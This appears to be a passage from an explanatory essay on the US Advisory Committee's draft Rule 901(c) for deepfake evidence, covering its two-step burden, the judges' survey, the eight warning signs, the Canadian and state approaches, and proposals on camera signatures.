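Daniel Capra, a law professor at Fordham University, is the committee's reporter and researches and drafts its proposals. In *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Capra (2024) reviewed several ideas, including having the judge decide authenticity and requiring corroboration. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, proposed a third idea, which would have required the challenger to prove that an item was more likely than not fake before the other side had to do anything.

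The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules was in no hurry to adopt a deepfake rule, reporting in 2024 that courts had coped with forged evidence for years under the existing rules. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* quoted experts who thought this approach too cautious. By November 2024 the committee had a working draft, whose note described a deepfake as a recording "altered by artificial intelligence" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2024).

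That wording could have caught ordinary phone videos, because phones use AI to sharpen and brighten what they record. In a submission to the committee, law professor Delfino (2025) argued for the narrower term "generative artificial intelligence", so that nobody could challenge a genuine security video merely because software had sharpened it. The committee agreed. In 2025 it decided to hold the draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment, to have it ready if problems arose (UIC Law Library, *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*).

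### Rule 901(c), step by step

Under the draft before the committee in May 2026, a party who says that generative AI fabricated a recording, in whole or in part, must first present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". Rule 901 sets the same low test for the party offering the recording. An expert's finding might be enough, as might proof that the man in the picture has never been to the place it shows.

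If the challenger has no such evidence, the objection fails and the ordinary rule applies. If the challenger does have it, the party offering the recording must persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic.

The second test requires more proof than the ordinary one, and it makes the judge, rather than the jury, decide whether the recording is probably genuine before it can be admitted. Suppose a judge hears both sides and thinks the bystander's video is 40 per cent likely to be genuine. Under the ordinary rule she should still admit it, because a reasonable juror could find it genuine. Under the draft she would have to exclude it, and the jury would never see the eleven blows it shows. If she thought it 60 per cent likely to be genuine, she would admit it under either test, and the prosecutor could still challenge it before the jury.

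The draft also requires the challenger to give reasonable notice before trial so that the other side has time to respond, unless the judge excuses the challenger from doing so. It defines generative AI. It covers recordings offered with a certificate under Rule 902 as well as those offered through a witness, so a police force could not avoid a well-supported challenge by filing a technician's certificate.

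The committee's explanatory note also says judges already have the power to stop lawyers who, without evidence, try to make jurors doubt everything they see. It cites *Lee v. City of Troy*, in which a federal court in New York set aside a judgment for the defence because the defence lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". This protection may matter more to the bystander than the rule itself, since a spokesman's misleading claim that real footage is signed these days would sway jurors too.

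Draft Rule 901(c) does not address selective footage. The defence could not use it against the police clip that ends before the first blow, because AI did not make the clip.

### The witness who was there

According to the note, once the challenger has met the first test, testimony from a witness with knowledge "will not ordinarily prove more likely than not" that the item is authentic. The committee reasons that such a witness may believe a deepfake is genuine.

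In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 dispute over a recorded phone call, a federal court in Virginia accepted the recording because someone who knew the defendant's voice identified it. A witness who only recognises the voice may not be able to tell a real recording from a clone, which is made to sound like that person. Capra used the case to argue for the proposed rule.

The reasoning is much weaker for someone who made the recording herself. The woman at the bus stop relies on her memory of standing there and holding the phone, not on how the scene looks. She could be lying, or somebody could have altered the copy in court since she posted it, but a good fake cannot easily fool her about whether she filmed an arrest. The note treats her testimony and the voice identification alike, and it would be fairer to separate them.

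The same sentence applies to the officer who wore the body camera, but he can rely on the camera's log and its supplier, while she has only her phone, if she still has it.

The second test would help her in one way, because judges do not have to follow the evidence rules, except those on privilege, when deciding whether evidence is admissible. The defence could therefore give the judge a written statement from a witness too frightened to come to court, even though a jury normally could not read it.

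### Eight warning signs

Capra later proposed adding a list of eight facts that could help a challenger meet the first test. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, sets out the list from Capra's memo of 15 September and notes that at most two of the eight describe anything a viewer could see or hear. The others concern the file's documentation and the circumstances around it. The list would apply to the two recordings of the arrest roughly as follows.

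| Warning sign | The bystander's video | The police clip |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or odd metadata | Platforms usually strip it from the posted copy | The evidence system keeps it |
| Inconsistent timestamps | Copying a file between phones can change its dates | The log gives times for recording and upload |
| Unexplained edits or compression artefacts | The platform recompressed the video | The clip is an extract, but the log can explain the cut |
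| No native file, only a copy | A serious problem if she has lost her phone | The full recording is on a server |
| Custody gaps that allow tampering | She held the file alone for months | The camera may hold the file for days before upload |
| Glitches in sound or synchronisation | Likelier on an old phone and after recompression | Possible, but the supplier can explain them |
| The offering party's known use of generative AI | The accused man's use would count, since he offers the video | A force that drafts reports with AI might qualify |
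| Independent evidence that contradicts the recording | The officers' testimony | The bystander's video and testimony |

The list is only a guide, and a judge could decide that any one of these facts proves little. But several of them often share one innocent cause. If the woman posted her video and then lost her phone, the file in court would have no metadata, visible compression and no native original. Suppose a judge initially puts the chance that the video is fake at 5 per cent and believes each sign doubles the odds. If she treats the three signs as independent, her estimate rises to 30 per cent. If she recognises that posting a video produces all three, whether it is real or fake, her estimate should stay close to 5 per cent.

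The last sign is the easiest to abuse. If a video shows officers striking a man eleven times and they testify that they struck him three times, their testimony contradicts the video. On a literal reading, the officers' own testimony could then force the video's maker to prove it genuine.

The video in *Amyda* could have been excluded under this proposal. It had no native file and no known history, and an ambitious defence lawyer would argue that this met the first test. If the judge agreed, the victim's recognition of her own bedroom and her attacker's tattoo would "ordinarily" not be enough, and the prosecution had little else to authenticate the video. A judge could still find such specific details convincing, but the note would discourage that finding.

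A defendant who challenges police footage needs the evidence that would show tampering, such as the log and the original file, before he can meet the first test, but the police hold that evidence. Christopher Manska went to the Minnesota Supreme Court to get one log. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant who said that wiretap recordings were fabricated asked to inspect the original capture equipment. A federal court in California refused and told him he could make his argument to the jury. Under the draft rule, someone in his position would need the equipment even more.

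### What 931 judges reported

In November 2025 several committee members wanted to know how common the problem was before they proposed anything, and the chair, Judge Jesse Furman, suggested a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research arm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*. The center sent the survey in January 2026 to all federal trial, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and to the judges of two specialist courts. It got 931 replies, a 45 per cent response rate.

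Fifteen judges had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or sound recording as a deepfake. Ten had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Most of the thirteen trial and magistrate judges among them had seen such challenges only in civil cases.

Among judges who had never faced a challenge and gave an opinion, 55 per cent wanted an amendment, compared with five of the fifteen who had faced one. Fifteen judges are too few to support a firm conclusion, but their answers suggest that the problem may seem more manageable to judges who have dealt with it. Of the judges without experience, 82 per cent said they would require the challenger to make some initial showing, while those who had handled a challenge were almost evenly split on whether they had done so. This supports the case for a uniform first step.

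The survey counted objections, so it does not measure how many fakes went unnoticed, but a judge in Texas happened to report one. An informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person based on it. The government later had the case dismissed without explanation, and the evidence was revealed to be false in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Brinsa notes that nobody has established that AI made the evidence. Either way, Rule 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment, because the rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply to grand juries.

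The survey also does not cover state courts, which hear most American criminal and family cases. A Virginia judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. No survey of judges can count the genuine recordings that lawyers left out because they feared a fight over authenticity, and those cases would matter most to someone in the bystander's position.

### Whether judges would do better than jurors

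Capra's best argument for the rule is that Rule 901 requires too little proof once a challenger has real evidence of fakery, because one plausible witness is enough to get a fake before the jury. He thinks judges will be better than jurors at spotting fakes because they would see many such disputes. He also argues that rulemaking is slow, since even if the committee had published the draft in May 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, was among those who asked for a deepfake rule, because somebody could alter crime scene footage to include an innocent suspect.

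Nobody has shown that judges are better than other people at spotting fake recordings. The *Mendones* judge caught a crude fake and admitted that she could not assess the rest. In a forthcoming article, the legal scholars Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier argue that the federal rules assume, without saying so, that the judges, jurors and lawyers who decide authenticity can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. The article's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The image studies described earlier give good reason to doubt that assumption. If it is false, moving the decision from jurors to a judge helps only when the judge relies on something other than her eyes, such as the file's history, and that favours whoever keeps the best records.

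The law professor Edward Cheng opposes a new rule for a related reason. As fakes spread, he argues, jurors will stop trusting video in itself and will trust it only as much as they trust its source. Courts have handled other weak kinds of evidence, including eyewitness identification, through cross-examination and expert testimony. He accepts that signatures built into phones could preserve some of video's independent value. Capra replies that jurors would be fooled for years before they adjusted, and that general scepticism would lead them to treat real and fake videos alike. The change Cheng predicts would also hurt unknown witnesses, who turned to recordings because their word alone was not enough.

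A third position is that the threat is real but rule makers should see more of it before drafting. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the group LCJ, listed among the questions for the committee whether any rule is needed and whether litigants and companies could work with one as the technology changes.

### The October panel and the stalled project

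On 7 May 2026 the committee postponed a decision. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* that the committee would study the survey and organise a symposium of trial lawyers and technical experts. Furman thought getting the rule right was worth a year's delay.

The symposium took place in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee she does not expect that any scientific method will be able to detect AI images in the future, and that there is no universal way to verify content because each company uses its own watermarks. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both have worked on C2PA's Content Credentials, so they have a professional interest in provenance as the alternative to detection. They may still be right, but Anderson's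 remark is a forecast, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) noted that few cases had been reported so far.

If they are right, the challenger's first step also becomes harder, because an expert will find nothing in a perfect fake. The challenger would then rely mostly on the warning signs about paperwork, which would count against genuine and fabricated recordings alike.

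The committee has not approved the draft. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, amid complaints about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI. Shelving the project would leave *Amyda* and *M.S.* as rival models. Although the draft is not law, a dissenting judge has already relied on it.

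### Canada and the states

The Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, has published guidance that does not change the law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the guidance warns of both fabricated evidence and false claims that real evidence is fake. It tells judges to decide such claims on the rest of the evidence, without accepting them merely because the technology exists or dismissing them out of hand. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), one of the Ontario rulings the guidance cites, the court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage.

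The Canadian approach sets no fixed second requirement, so the judge would decide how much weight to give the bystander's testimony. This approach is also less predictable. Mach (2026) reports in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* that Canadian lawyers expect more of both kinds of dispute. Ontario has gone further than the Council by drafting special rules on AI evidence for civil cases.

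Louisiana changed its code of civil procedure in 2025 so that lawyers must use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before offering it. The duty applies whether or not the other side disputes the evidence, and it can burden honest witnesses, since a careful lawyer will want to know where a stranger's video came from before using it. The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) for January lists draft changes to Utah's Rules 707 and 901, modelled on the federal work.

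### Signatures under the draft, and a safeguard for recordings without one

Neither the text of Rule 901(c) nor the note published with it in 2026 mentions signatures. An article reproduced in the committee's papers suggested that courts could require recording devices to sign what they capture, but the draft did not include this. The Canadian guidance does not change the law, and Louisiana's duty of diligence does not depend on any particular technology. So none of the three gives a signature formal weight.

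Signatures could still decide cases under the draft, because its second step depends on the judge's estimate of how likely a recording is to be genuine. For the judge who thought a video 40 per cent likely to be genuine, a camera signature that multiplied the odds by ten would raise the estimate to 87 per cent, and she would admit the video. She could consider a checking tool's report without requiring the formal proof that a jury would need.

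A missing signature can also lead a judge to exclude a video. Suppose she thinks an unsigned video is 60 per cent likely to be genuine before she considers the missing signature, and then reasons that half of all genuine recordings are now signed and hardly any fakes are. If she knows nothing about the phone, she should halve the odds that the video is genuine, which lowers her estimate to 43 per cent. The draft's "more likely than not" test would then require her to exclude it. Under the ordinary rule, the jury would see the video but give it somewhat less weight because of the same doubt.

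The committee could prevent this by adding a sentence to its note saying that a judge may count a missing signature against a recording only if the challenger shows that the device would have signed it and that the signature would have survived in the copy before the court. The missing signature would then not count against the woman's recording, because her four-year-old phone would not have signed it. Someone who claimed to have taken a photograph with a Pixel 10's own camera app, and who produced the phone with an unsigned original on it, would have to explain why the signature was missing. A judge would no longer need to guess how many people sign their recordings.

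The note should also say how a witness whose recording is unsigned can meet the second test. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner whose article is in the committee's papers, finds that examining the source device is the most reliable way to settle a serious dispute, because a genuine picture sits among thousands of others with consistent dates, file names and system records. The committee could say that this examination, together with testimony from the person who made the recording, is ordinarily enough.

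The bystander would lose some privacy, since a phone holds far more than one video, and her side would have to find an examiner. Federal judges can already appoint a neutral expert, who could examine only the video and its related records and report nothing else. A judge who orders that for the bystander's phone should order the police to produce the full recording and its log at the same time, since the defence needs both to meet the first test against the police clip.
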